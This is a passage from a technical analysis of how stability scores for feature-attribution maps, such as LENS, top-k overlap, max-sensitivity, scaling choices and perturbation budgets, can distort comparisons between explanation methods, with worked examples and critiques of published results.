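Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a perturbed top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the perturbed top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal ordinary top-k overlap. With 3 × 3 windows ($w = 1$), precision and recall in the vertical line example are both 1 when the line moves one column and both 0 when it moves 100.

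Precision and recall can differ a lot. On MNIST, an attack on the Integrated Gradients maps of an ordinarily trained network left an overlap of 0.46 between the original and perturbed top pixels. With 3 × 3 windows, precision was 0.94 but recall was only 0.62. Nearly every original top pixel still had a perturbed-map top pixel within its window. However, more than a third of the perturbed map's top pixels were not near any original one, which precision alone would not show.

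Kamath and colleagues also adapt rank correlation by replacing each pixel's score with the average over its window before computing Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. In the line example, 3 × 3 averaging raises rho from about 0 to 0.66 when the line moves one column, and leaves it at about 0 when the line moves 100. They prove that averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so any existing upper bound on that distance still applies.

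Their last change is to select a "diverse" top $k$, because the highest-scoring pixels often cluster in one part of an image even when several parts matter. The procedure picks the highest-scoring pixel, rules out all the others in its window, and repeats with the remaining pixels until it has $k$ pixels.

Combining windows with diverse pixels can raise the score considerably. For one photograph of a flower, an attack reduced the ordinary top-1,000 overlap to 0.14. LENS recall was 0.40 with 5 × 5 windows alone and 0.95 with both 5 × 5 windows and diverse pixels. Kamath and colleagues take such results as evidence that much of the apparent fragility comes from the metric.

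### The chance level

Some of this rise would occur even if the two maps were unrelated. If the perturbed top pixels were scattered at random, the expected recall would be the share of the image that the windows around the original top pixels cover. With 7 × 7 windows around 1,000 randomly placed pixels on a 224 × 224 image, a given pixel away from the border escapes all the windows with a probability of about

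$$\left(1 - \frac{1000}{50176}\right)^{49} \approx 0.37.$$

After a small correction for the border, the windows cover about 62% of the image. The chance level is therefore about 0.62, compared with 0.02 for ordinary overlap.

Windows around spaced-out pixels cover even more of the image, because they overlap less. If the original map's top 1,000 pixels lay on a regular grid, seven pixels apart, their windows would cover 98% of the image, and almost any perturbed map would have a recall of about 0.98. If they formed one solid square, their windows would cover only about 3%.

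Kamath and colleagues compare LENS with ordinary overlap, but not with a chance level. The table adds a chance level to their results on Integrated Gradients maps of ordinarily trained networks, under the attack that targets the top pixels. The last column gives the estimated recall for two maps with randomly ranked pixels.

| Dataset and windows | Ordinary overlap | LENS recall | Recall for random maps |
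|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 3 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Flower, 5 × 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Flower, 5 × 5, diverse | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, 7 × 7 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, 7 × 7, diverse | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

(For the diverse rows, the ordinary overlap is between the two sets of diverse pixels.)

The Fashion-MNIST result supports Kamath and colleagues, because recall is well above the random level, which means that many of the top pixels moved only slightly. On Flower and ImageNet, ordinary LENS recall is below the random level. Most of the perturbed top pixels there had no original top pixel within two or three pixels, so the attack did much more than shift the top pixels slightly. Clustered top pixels have a lower chance level than scattered ones, however, so the low recall doesn't show that the maps were less alike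 than random ones.

The diverse results are the least informative because their high values, 0.95 and 0.73, are about what two random maps would produce. The chance level may be somewhat lower for real maps if their diverse pixels are packed closely together, but even with the tightest possible packing, the 5 × 5 windows would cover more than half of a Flower image.

The solution is to compute the covered share $q$ for each image and report $(\text{recall} - q)/(1 - q)$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The same correction works for precision, with windows around the perturbed top pixels.

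High LENS scores under this attack are also weak evidence about the worst case, because the attack targets ordinary overlap. Kamath and colleagues tried targeting LENS precision directly, but the new attack was weaker than the original, even when measured with LENS. They conclude that attacking LENS may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds an effective attack, it is hard to know how much of the apparent stability would remain under one.

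Other scores that tolerate small shifts also need a chance level. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues average each map over 3 × 3 windows and scale it to sum to 1, so that it resembles a probability distribution. Their agreement score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike LENS, this score needs no cut-off and uses the sizes of the attribution values.

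They attacked the maps of a ResNet-50 network on images of skin lesions. The simple gradient was more stable than DeepLIFT by agreement (0.75 against 0.62) but less stable by SSIM (0.29 against 0.47). DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Repetto and colleagues suggest that the gradient maps kept their overall layout while individual pixels changed. That is possible, but maps with widely scattered scores also tend to agree by chance. Two maps of unrelated, normally distributed noise, with negative values removed as in these experiments, would have an agreement of about 0.9.

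### Whether people agree with LENS

Kamath and colleagues also ran a survey to find out which score is closer to human judgement. Each question showed an image from the Flower dataset with two unlabelled attribution maps, one for the original image and one for a perturbed version. Participants chose one of five answers, which the researchers classed as agreeing with LENS or with top-k overlap.

| Answer | Classed as agreeing with |
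|---|---|
| Both maps explain the image well and are similar | LENS |
| Both maps explain the image well but are dissimilar | LENS |
| Only the original map explains the image well, and the other is different | Top-k overlap |
| Only the perturbed map explains the image well, and the other is different | LENS |
| Neither map explains the image well | Neither |

By this classification, 70.37% of the answers agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k overlap. But LENS measures whether two maps are similar, and only the first answer means that they are. The second and fourth mean that the maps differ, which fits a low overlap at least as well as a high LENS score. Kamath and colleagues reason that overlap is misleading whenever people find the perturbed map as good as the original or better, but that is a judgement about the maps' quality, which neither score measures.

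The classification also makes a majority for LENS likely. If participants chose at random among the first four answers, 75% of their answers would count as agreeing with LENS, slightly more than in the actual survey.

The detailed results raise further doubts. The 70.37% seems to come from a single pair of maps with a LENS precision of 0.93, and it matches 19 out of 27 answers. For another attacked image, LENS precision was 0.52, but the share of answers classed as agreeing with LENS was higher, at 81.48%. For an image with random noise, the two figures were 0.80 and 93.55%. If people's answers followed LENS, the pair with the highest precision should have had the highest share. For another pair, with a LENS precision of 0.88, more than half of the answers classed as agreeing with LENS preferred the perturbed map, so those participants had called the maps different.

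LENS scores also fail to match visual similarity in one of Kamath and colleagues' own examples, a digit from MNIST. They describe the map after one kind of random noise as visibly less like the original than the map after another kind, but the first map scored 1.0 on LENS and the second scored 0.99. A more direct test would be to have people rate how similar many pairs of maps look, then check which score best predicts their ratings.

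## How scaling, signs and absolute values alter a score

Software almost always processes attribution maps before comparing them. It may rescale each map, take absolute values, multiply the scores by the input or combine the colour channels. These steps can change which map is rated least stable, but papers often mention them only in an appendix.

Some scaling is necessary because maps from different methods have different units. A simple gradient gives the change in output per unit of input, an Integrated Gradients map is in units of output, and many heatmaps run from 0 to 1. Raw distances are also hard to compare between models. For example, multiplying a classifier's logits by ten doesn't change its predicted classes but makes the gradient maps, and the distances between them, ten times as large.

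### Four ways to scale a map

Yeh and colleagues divide each map by its own Euclidean length, so that every map has length one. Captum, a software library for explaining PyTorch models, divides the distance between two maps by the length of the original map. Another option is to divide each map by its largest absolute score. Binder and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its second moment, which is the average of its squared scores:

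$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \phi_j^2}}.$$

The table applies each remedy to the six-feature map (10, 9, 8, 1, 0.9, 0.8) used earlier for the rank-based scores. Map A swaps the fourth and sixth values, map B doubles every value, and map C swaps the third and fourth.

| Scaling | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 15.7 | 9.9 |
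| Each map to length one | 0.018 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Distance divided by the original's length | 0.018 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Each map divided by its largest score | 0.028 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Each map divided by the root of its second moment | 0.044 | 0 | 1.54 |

Without scaling, map B is the least stable. When every map is scaled to length one, B gets a perfect 0 and C is the least stable. With Captum's method, B is again the least stable, because it is double the original map and so differs from it by the original's length.

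The reason is that a raw distance combines a change in size with a change in pattern. For two maps $a$ and $b$, with $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ as the same maps at length one,

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \big(\|a\|-\|b\|\big)^2 + \|a\|\,\|b\|\,\|\hat a-\hat b\|^2.$$

The whole distance comes from the first term, the change in size, for map B and from the change in pattern for map C. Unit-length and second-moment scaling remove the first term because they give both maps the same length. Dividing each map by its largest score removes that term for map B but not always, because the scaled maps can still differ in length. Dividing by the original map's length removes the units but keeps both kinds of change.

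Distances between maps of length one also have a fixed range, from 0 for identical patterns to about 1.41 for maps at right angles and 2 for exact opposites. This range helps to catch inconsistencies. Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of 0.56 for the gradient multiplied by the input in their main MNIST results. In an appendix, the same method scores 2.32 on an ordinary MNIST network, which is impossible if the scaling and the distance use the same norm. The values for SHAP and for one of their own methods are identical in both places, so the treatment of the maps probably differed between methods.

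The discrepancy affects how large an improvement seems. The appendix compares the ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, whose value is 0.21. This is an elevenfold drop if the ordinary network's value is 2.32, but less than a threefold drop if it is 0.56.

### Maps close to zero and single large scores

Scaling by length becomes unreliable when a map is close to zero. In the earlier ReLU model, the gradient map is (0, 0) on one side of the kink and (1, 1) on the other. Dividing (0, 0) by its length gives 0/0. *FRInGe* adds a small constant to the length, so the zero map stays at zero and lies at a distance of 1 from the scaled version of (1, 1). The scaling function in attribench, a library of attribution metrics, divides each map by its largest absolute score with no such safeguard, so a map of zeros produces an undefined result.

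Captum replaces a length of exactly zero with 1, so the score is the raw distance, 1.41. But if the original map were (0.000001, 0), Captum would divide by 0.000001 and the score would be about 1.4 million.

Scaling maps to unit length can exaggerate changes between maps that are small but not zero. After scaling, the distance between (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) is 1.41, the same as between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Very small gradients are common when the explained output is a probability close to 1, where the probability curve is nearly flat. Negligible changes can then dominate a maximum or a mean. An evaluator could set a minimum length, leave out maps below it and report how many were left out.

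Dividing by the largest score makes the result depend on a single pixel. Suppose all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 map have a score of 1, and a perturbation raises one of them to 2. After this scaling, the changed pixel still has a score of 1, while every other score falls to 0.5. The distance between the original and perturbed maps is 112, half the length of the original map. If both maps are instead scaled to length one, the distance is 0.0045.

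Binder and colleagues object to scaling by the maximum for a related reason. For normally distributed scores, the expected maximum grows with the number of pixels, whereas an average converges. They accept that scaling for display needs a bounded range so that people can see the colours, but argue that scaling for comparison has a different purpose.

They use the second moment instead of the more common standard deviation because it measures scores from zero, which stands for no contribution to the prediction. The standard deviation measures how far scores lie from their mean, which has no special meaning in the maps they study. The choice matters for nearly uniform maps. If five features score 10 and one scores 10.1, the standard deviation is 0.037. Moving the extra 0.1 to another feature gives a distance of 3.8 after division by the standard deviation, but 0.014 after division by the root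 of the second moment.

Second-moment scaling and unit-length scaling always rank pairs of maps in the same order, because the scaled maps differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. That factor is 224 for a 224 × 224 map, so distances from papers that use different scalings are not comparable. The mean squared error between two maps after second-moment scaling equals the squared distance between them after unit-length scaling.

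### When the overall size matters

Whether an attribution map should count as stable when all its scores double depends on how people use it. If they see only a heatmap, the change may be invisible, because display software usually fits the colours to each map's own range. If they read the numbers, the change matters, because it means that every feature has twice as much effect per unit in a gradient map, or that the prediction is twice as far from the baseline prediction in an Integrated Gradients map.

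Removing size from both a stability score and a faithfulness score can hide serious errors. Besides scaling maps to length one for max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues multiply each map by whatever constant makes its predictions fit best before they compute infidelity. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, give the formula for this constant:

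$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top\phi(x))\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top\phi(x))^2\big]},$$

where $I$ is the perturbation that infidelity subtracts from the input. For the model $g(x) = 3x$, a map that gives the only feature a score of 1 understates its effect by a factor of three. Here $\beta$ is 3, which corrects the error completely and makes the infidelity 0.

Because the constant differs for each input, a method could return the right pattern at a random positive scale every time without penalty on either score. Such a map would be useless for estimating how much the output will change.

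*FRInGe* does not correct for scale in its infidelity formula, so errors in the size of the attributions count, but its stability score removes size. Its Magnitude Aligned Scoring measure compares a pixel's share of the total attribution with the pixel's effect on the model's confidence. Because it uses shares, this measure stays the same when every attribution score is doubled, despite its name.

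A simple solution is to report the ratio of the two maps' lengths along with the unit-length distance. Map B would then have a ratio of 2 and a distance of 0, and map C would have a ratio of 1 and a distance of 0.63.

### Signs, absolute values and clipping

A negative score usually means that a feature counts against the prediction or that increasing it lowers the output. Taking absolute values discards this information, and clipping replaces every negative score with zero. If a feature's score goes from −3 to 3, the change is 6 with signs kept, 3 after clipping and 0 with absolute values.

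Taking absolute values never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, because $\big||a_i|-|b_i|\big| \le |a_i-b_i|$ for every feature. This also holds for maps scaled to length one, since taking absolute values does not change a map's length. After scaling to length one, two large maps of unrelated, normally distributed noise are about 1.41 apart if they keep their signs, 1.17 apart if negative values are clipped to zero, and 0.85 apart if absolute values are taken. Two signed maps that are 0.85 apart may therefore agree substantially, while unsigned maps at the same distance may be unrelated.

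Rank correlation has no such shift, since unrelated maps have an average correlation of 0 with or without signs. But absolute values can still change the result greatly. Yeh and colleagues replaced the final layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier with random weights and computed the rank correlation between the maps before and after. A lower correlation is better in this test. Square, their own method, minimises infidelity for the removal of square patches.

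| Method | With signs | With absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that every method passes if the maps keep their signs. With absolute values, Square has by far the lowest correlation, which they take as evidence that a map with low infidelity is faithful to the model. But SmoothGrad does slightly better than Square when the signs are kept.

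The choice between signed and unsigned maps also decided an earlier result. Integrated Gradients failed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, who used unsigned maps. Binder and colleagues report that the method passed when Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test with signed maps in 2018.

Unsigned maps from before and after a model's weights are randomized can correlate highly even if the attribution method is sensitive to the model. Suppose the lower layers compute one internal feature, with slopes of 5 and 0.1 for two pixels, and randomizing the final layer changes its multiplier from 2 to −2. The gradient map changes from (10, 0.2) to (−10, −0.2). This reverses the order of the pixels if the maps keep their signs, but not if they use absolute values. Binder and colleagues argue more generally that a pixel with no effect on the unchanged layers cannot affect the output,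 whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should keep some of its pattern.

Clipping can also reverse a comparison between methods. Murphy and Shrestha removed and restored pixels in order of importance and measured the effect on the model's output. Higher values mean the ranking identified influential pixels better.

| Model and method | Ranked by absolute value | Ranked after clipping |
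|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Vision transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Vision transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.164 | 0.209 |

Top-k overlap depends on whether features are ranked by signed score, clipped score or absolute value. In the map (5, −9, 1), the top feature is the first by signed score or after negative scores are clipped to zero, but the second by absolute value.

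### Multiplying by the input

Some methods multiply each gradient by the feature's value to estimate its contribution. If a pixel's gradient goes from $g$ to $g'$ while its value goes from $x$ to $x'$, the product changes by

$$g'x' - gx = (g'-g)\,x' + g\,(x'-x).$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input shrinks the effect of gradient changes where the input is close to zero, but it also makes the attribution change wherever the input itself changes. In Yeh and colleagues' results on MNIST, multiplication lowers max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.56 for the simple gradient and from 0.77 to 0.47 for Integrated Gradients, but raises it from 0.23 to 0.28 for SmoothGrad.

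Multiplying by the input shrinks SmoothGrad's stability advantage over the simple gradient from nearly fourfold to twofold, and the formula suggests why. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so multiplication suppresses most of the background noise. SmoothGrad has already averaged away much of that noise, so it benefits less, and the change in the input adds to its score. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing maps that include the multiplication separately from maps that don't, because the two kinds describe different things.

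The effect also depends on which input value is represented as zero. Gevaert and colleagues shift their image data to have a mean of zero, so multiplying by the input suppresses pixels of average brightness instead of black ones.

### Combining colour channels

An attribution for a colour image usually has a separate score for the red, green and blue value of each pixel. Murphy and Shrestha add the three signed scores. Gevaert and colleagues average them and mention the largest absolute value as an alternative. *FRInGe* uses the largest absolute value to rank pixels, but keeps the channels separate in its stability score.

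Suppose a pixel's three scores are (3, −3, 0). The table gives the size of the change for two perturbed versions.

| Treatment | Change to (−3, 3, 0) | Change to (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 8.49 | 3 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 0 | 0 |

The first change is much larger than the second when the channels are kept separate. Only the second change affects a signed sum, and neither affects the largest absolute value. The average of the three channels is a third of their sum, but this difference disappears once every map is scaled to length one.

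The order of the steps also affects the score. Murphy and Shrestha add the channels before taking absolute values, which gives this pixel a score of 0. An example in the Quantus documentation takes absolute values first, which gives it a score of 6.

### What papers and libraries do by default

The table compares how current papers and libraries prepare maps for max-sensitivity.

| Source | Scaling | Score for map B |
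|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Each map to length one | 0 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | Each map to length one | 0 |
| *FRInGe* | Each map to length one | 0 |
| attribench | Each map divided by its largest absolute score | 0 |
| Captum | Distance divided by the original map's length | 1 |
| Quantus | None | Above 0 |

Entries with the same score for map B can have different scores for other maps. Gevaert and colleagues measure the largest change in any single score instead of the Euclidean distance. With Euclidean unit-length scaling, that measure would lower the result for map C from 0.63 to 0.45. *FRInGe* also divides by the size of the perturbation.

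Captum cites Yeh and colleagues as the source of its metric, but does not scale the perturbed map to length one. It treats every colour channel as a separate set of features. It does not take absolute values, so it keeps any signs the attribution method returns.

In the Quantus documentation, the function's definition turns scaling off by default, but the description of the same setting gives the default as on. If a user turns it on without choosing a method, Quantus divides by the maximum, and the score for map B falls to 0. Quantus also has a function for second-moment scaling. The max-sensitivity formula in Quantus includes a denominator, but the documentation does not specify what the denominator measures, so the table cannot give an exact value for map B.

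Absolute values are off by default in Quantus, although its example turns them on. Quantus' *User guidelines* list scaling and the choice between signed and unsigned maps among the choices that usually influence results significantly. They also warn that the original authors have not verified the library's versions of their metrics. To make a result reproducible, a paper therefore needs to give the scaling, the treatment of signs and channels, and the order of these steps, as well as the library and the metric.

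## How the size and kind of perturbation alter a score

Two papers can compare and scale their maps in the same way and still get very different scores because they use different perturbation budgets.

### Radius and norm

Some papers limit how far each feature may change, for example by up to 0.02 in either direction. Others limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The same number means very different things in the two norms when the input has many features. If each of $d$ features receives independent uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$, the length of the noise is about

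$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx r\sqrt{d/3}.$$

| Input | Features | Length of ±0.02 noise | Length of ±0.1 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular record | 10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 4.5 | 22 |

Noise of ±0.02 per feature has about 120 times the Euclidean length on a large photograph as on a ten-feature record. A Euclidean radius of 0.1 allows one feature to change by 0.1, but if the change is spread evenly over the photograph, each value moves by only 0.00026, less than a tenth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

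The units of the perturbation also matter. Many image models subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.22. Noise of ±0.02 covers about five brightness steps if the evaluator adds it before this conversion, but only about one if it is added afterwards. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar perturb the image before the conversion so that the perturbation size stays in pixel units.

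With so many features, the length of the noise vector hardly varies. For ±0.02 noise on a 224 × 224 photograph, the length is typically within about 0.005 of 4.48. Kiourti and colleagues noticed this clustering in their noisy images and objected that such samples miss many of the inputs similar to the original.

The clustering also undermines ratio scores based on random draws. *FRInGe* divides the distance between two maps of length one by the length of the noise. Such maps are at most 2 apart, so the score for a 224 × 224 photograph cannot exceed about 0.45. The network Inception-v3 normally takes 299 × 299 images, for which the noise has length 6.0, so the same change in the map scores 25% lower. The Lipschitz ratio is supposed to detect whether the map changes sharply very close to the input, but none of the random draws land there.

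### The number of samples

A sampled maximum is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and adding draws can raise it but never lower it. In the earlier ReLU example at (0.5, 0.37), the true value is 1.41, but few neighbouring inputs lie beyond the kink, so the estimate depends largely on the number of draws.

| Random draws | Chance of crossing the kink | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0.19 |
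| 50 | 51% | 0.72 |
| 200 | 94% | 1.33 |

Testing more inputs does not correct this error. With ten draws per input, the average over thousands of similar inputs would settle near 0.19. Average sensitivity does not have this problem.

Current settings differ in both radius and sample count. *FRInGe* uses 10 draws at ±0.02, while Yeh and colleagues used 50 at ±0.1. The larger radius and extra draws will usually produce greater distances. The formulas also differ, so if the largest distance were 0.5 in both cases, Yeh and colleagues would report 0.5, but *FRInGe* would report 0.11 for a 224 × 224 photograph.

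On very large inputs, the sampled maximum may provide little information beyond the mean, because random perturbations of nearly equal length often change the attribution map by similar amounts. This may be one reason max-sensitivity and average sensitivity ranked 13 attribution methods similarly in *DocXEval*, where inputs contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

Sample counts can also differ between methods within a single study. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for example, gave LIME and SHAP 40 evaluations and the other methods 200. Having fewer evaluations could not explain why LIME looked the least stable on MNIST, but if LIME had looked the most stable, it would have been unclear whether the method or the number of evaluations was responsible.

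Evaluators could avoid this ambiguity by plotting the largest ratio found against the number of evaluations, so that readers can compare all the methods at 40 evaluations. They would also need to fix LIME's random seed, because each extra evaluation is another chance for LIME's run-to-run variation to produce a large ratio.

### Random noise and worst-case search

A search can find changes that random sampling would almost never reach. Suppose a photograph lies some distance from a kink in the network. Random noise of up to ±0.02 per pixel value has a length of 4.5, but it spreads over 150,528 dimensions, so it typically moves the image only 0.012 towards the kink. A perturbation of the same length that points straight at the kink moves the image the full 4.5. If that direction involves all the pixel values about equally, the perturbation also stays within the ±0.02 limit.

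In general, the aimed perturbation moves $\sqrt d$ times as far in the chosen direction as a typical random one, or about 3 times as far for ten tabular features and 388 times for the photograph. More random draws barely close the gap. The largest movement towards the kink averages 1.5 times the typical movement among 10 draws, 2.2 times among 50, and only 3.9 times among 10,000.

Random noise can still change maps considerably, because a deep network has many kinks and the noise may cross many of them at once. Kamath and colleagues tested random sign noise, which moves every pixel value up or down by the full amount allowed. They argue that such noise can be as strong as established attacks on attribution maps when measured by top-k overlap. For Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained networks, the table compares the overlap after random noise with the overlap after the attack on the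 top pixels. The shared noise is a single random pattern added to every image.

| Dataset and limit | Separate noise for each image | Shared noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±0.3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ±0.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Flower, ±8/255 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The attack reduced overlap more than noise did in every case. Separate noise reduced it about three quarters as much as the attack on Fashion-MNIST, just under half as much on MNIST, and about a fifth as much on Flower. The results for shared noise are hard to generalise because they depend on one random pattern. Another pattern might have reduced overlap more on Flower or less on MNIST.

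Random noise had a greater effect on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 network, it reduced top-k overlap to 0.38 for the simple gradient, 0.26 for Integrated Gradients and 0.10 for LRP, all still above the roughly 0.02 expected for unrelated maps. Overlap can therefore fall substantially without any search, but a score under random noise does not measure how much further a search could lower it.

### Keeping only perturbations that preserve the prediction

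Random noise can change the prediction as well as the attribution map. Kiourti and colleagues added different kinds of noise to one CIFAR-10 photograph and counted how often the network misclassified the noisy image.

| Noise | Approximate length | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±0.05 | 1.6 | About 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.03 | 1.7 | Similar |
| Uniform, ±0.06 | 1.9 | 85% |
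| Normal, standard deviation 0.04 | 2.2 | About 97% |

The error rate depends more on the length of the noise vector than on the type of noise. The photograph may be unusually close to a decision boundary, so these rates are weak evidence about other images. In one of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's settings, the network kept 94.4% of its predictions under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15.

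When a perturbation changes the prediction, an evaluator can explain the new class, continue to explain the original class, or discard the perturbed input, and this choice can determine the whole score. For example, suppose a model gives class A a score of $x_1$ and class B a score of $x_2$, and predicts the class with the higher score. The gradient map is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. If the original prediction is A and 30% of the perturbed inputs switch it to B, explaining the new class gives an average sensitivity of 0.42 and a max-sensitivity of 1.41. Both sensitivities are 0 if the evaluator discards those inputs or continues to explain class A.

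Discarding the perturbed inputs that the network misclassifies tends to lower the sampled maximum, because fewer draws contribute to it. If the network misclassifies 85% of perturbed inputs, ten draws leave an average of 1.5 usable inputs, and about one time in five they leave none. The evaluator can keep drawing until enough inputs pass, but those inputs still come only from the part of the neighbourhood where the model's prediction stays the same.

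Filtering out perturbations that change the prediction matters most when comparing models. A model whose predictions change easily is tested on fewer and probably milder perturbations than a steadier model, so its maps may look more stable than they would on the full set. Comparisons of attribution methods on the same model avoid this problem if every method uses the same perturbed inputs, because the filter depends on the model and not on the map.

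Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report the share of predictions that pass the filter alongside their stability scores. They tested four networks on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, using five kinds of perturbation.

| Change | Average share of predictions kept | Highest share in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15° | 30.9% | 88.1% |
| Horizontal shift of 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0.6% |
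| Brightness × 1.5 | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Normal noise, standard deviation 0.15 | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| JPEG compression at quality 40 | 1.0% | 11.7% |

They conclude that filtering is essential because up to 99% of the pairs would otherwise compare explanations of different predictions. But their figures are inconsistent. They report an average of 63.3% for ImageNet across all networks and changes, yet even the highest shares in the table average only 41%. They also state that every setting kept at least 553 pairs, but 0.6% of their largest dataset of 40,000 images is 240.

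For COCO, the researchers replaced each network's output layer with a new one for 80 categories and did not train the networks further. If the new layer was untrained, its predictions were essentially arbitrary, so keeping only the inputs whose predictions did not change would not make the comparison more meaningful.

### Rotation, brightness and compression

Most stability scores add noise to the input, but real images also vary in angle, position, lighting and file quality. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the effects of these changes using SSIM, Spearman's rho and the Jaccard index of the top 100 attribution scores. The Jaccard index is the number of scores in both top-100 sets divided by the number in at least one. The table averages the results for Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of SHAP values. It also converts the paper's rho values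 from a scale of 0 to 1 back to the usual scale of −1 to 1.

| Kind of change | SSIM | Rho | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (rotation and shift) | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Photometric (brightness and noise) | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Maps were least stable under geometric changes on all three scores. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests with added noise alone overestimate stability. They acknowledge that almost no predictions stayed the same after the horizontal shift, and few did after the change in brightness on two datasets, so the comparison is mainly between one rotation and one level of noise.

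Rotation also has a problem that added noise does not. Turning an image by 15° moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by 13 pixels, and a point 100 pixels away by 26. If the map follows the object perfectly, its high scores end up in different places, and a comparison at fixed positions treats this as instability. To avoid this, an evaluator can reverse the transformation before comparing the maps:

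$$D\big(\phi(x),\; T^{-1}\phi(Tx)\big),$$

where $T$ rotates or shifts the image and $T^{-1}$ moves the map back. The comparison should leave out any areas that the transformation pushed outside the frame. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no such step, so part of the instability they found under rotation may be correct movement of the map. They also fill the empty corners with black, which creates new edges that the network may respond to.

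The lack of realignment may favour coarse maps. Grad-CAM had the highest combined stability score for every network and dataset. Its maps for convolutional networks start as a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image. A shift of 13 or 26 pixels is therefore less than one cell wide. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small changes.

A 15° rotation and a given level of noise have no natural common scale. Pixel distance is a poor guide because it depends on the image. For a photograph with pixel values typically around 0.5, multiplying the brightness by 1.5 can move the input by up to about 97 in Euclidean distance. The noise in the same study moves it by about 58, and ±0.02 noise moves it by 4.5. The researchers tested only one strength of each change. Testing several strengths would show whether rotation is still more disruptive than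 noise when both affect the model's predictions by a similar amount.

A change in brightness can also alter a contribution map legitimately. For a linear model with a black baseline, multiplying every pixel by 1.5 multiplies the Integrated Gradients map by 1.5. This change counts as instability unless the evaluator scales the maps to the same norm.

### Certified bounds

Searching within a given radius gives a lower bound on how much a map can change, while a certificate proves an upper bound. If a search finds a distance of 0.3 and a certificate gives a limit of 0.8, the true max-sensitivity is between the two. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) also mentions certificates for other kinds of change, such as adding or removing features from an explanation, and calls this literature "still emergent".

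Several certificates apply to a smoothed map, which combines the maps of many noisy copies of the input. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* averages the map $g$ over a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around the input. When the input moves by up to $\epsilon$, the ball moves with it, and only the parts that the two balls do not share can change the average. If no map is longer than $M$, the smoothed map $h$ can change by at most

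$$A = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the total volume that lies in exactly one of the two. The paper then gives a minimum cosine similarity between the original and perturbed smoothed maps:

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + A^2}}.$$

The reported minimums are modest, ranging from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, partly because the two balls overlap little in high dimensions. Even in the most favourable MNIST setting, with $r = 3.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, they share only about 5% of their volume.

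The true minimum can be lower than the formula for $T$ gives, because the formula describes a change at right angles to the original map, and a change that points partly backwards lowers the cosine further. For the earlier alarm model, $f(x) = |x_1 - x_2|$, the formula gives a minimum of 0.45. But by symmetry, the smoothed gradient maps at (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1.

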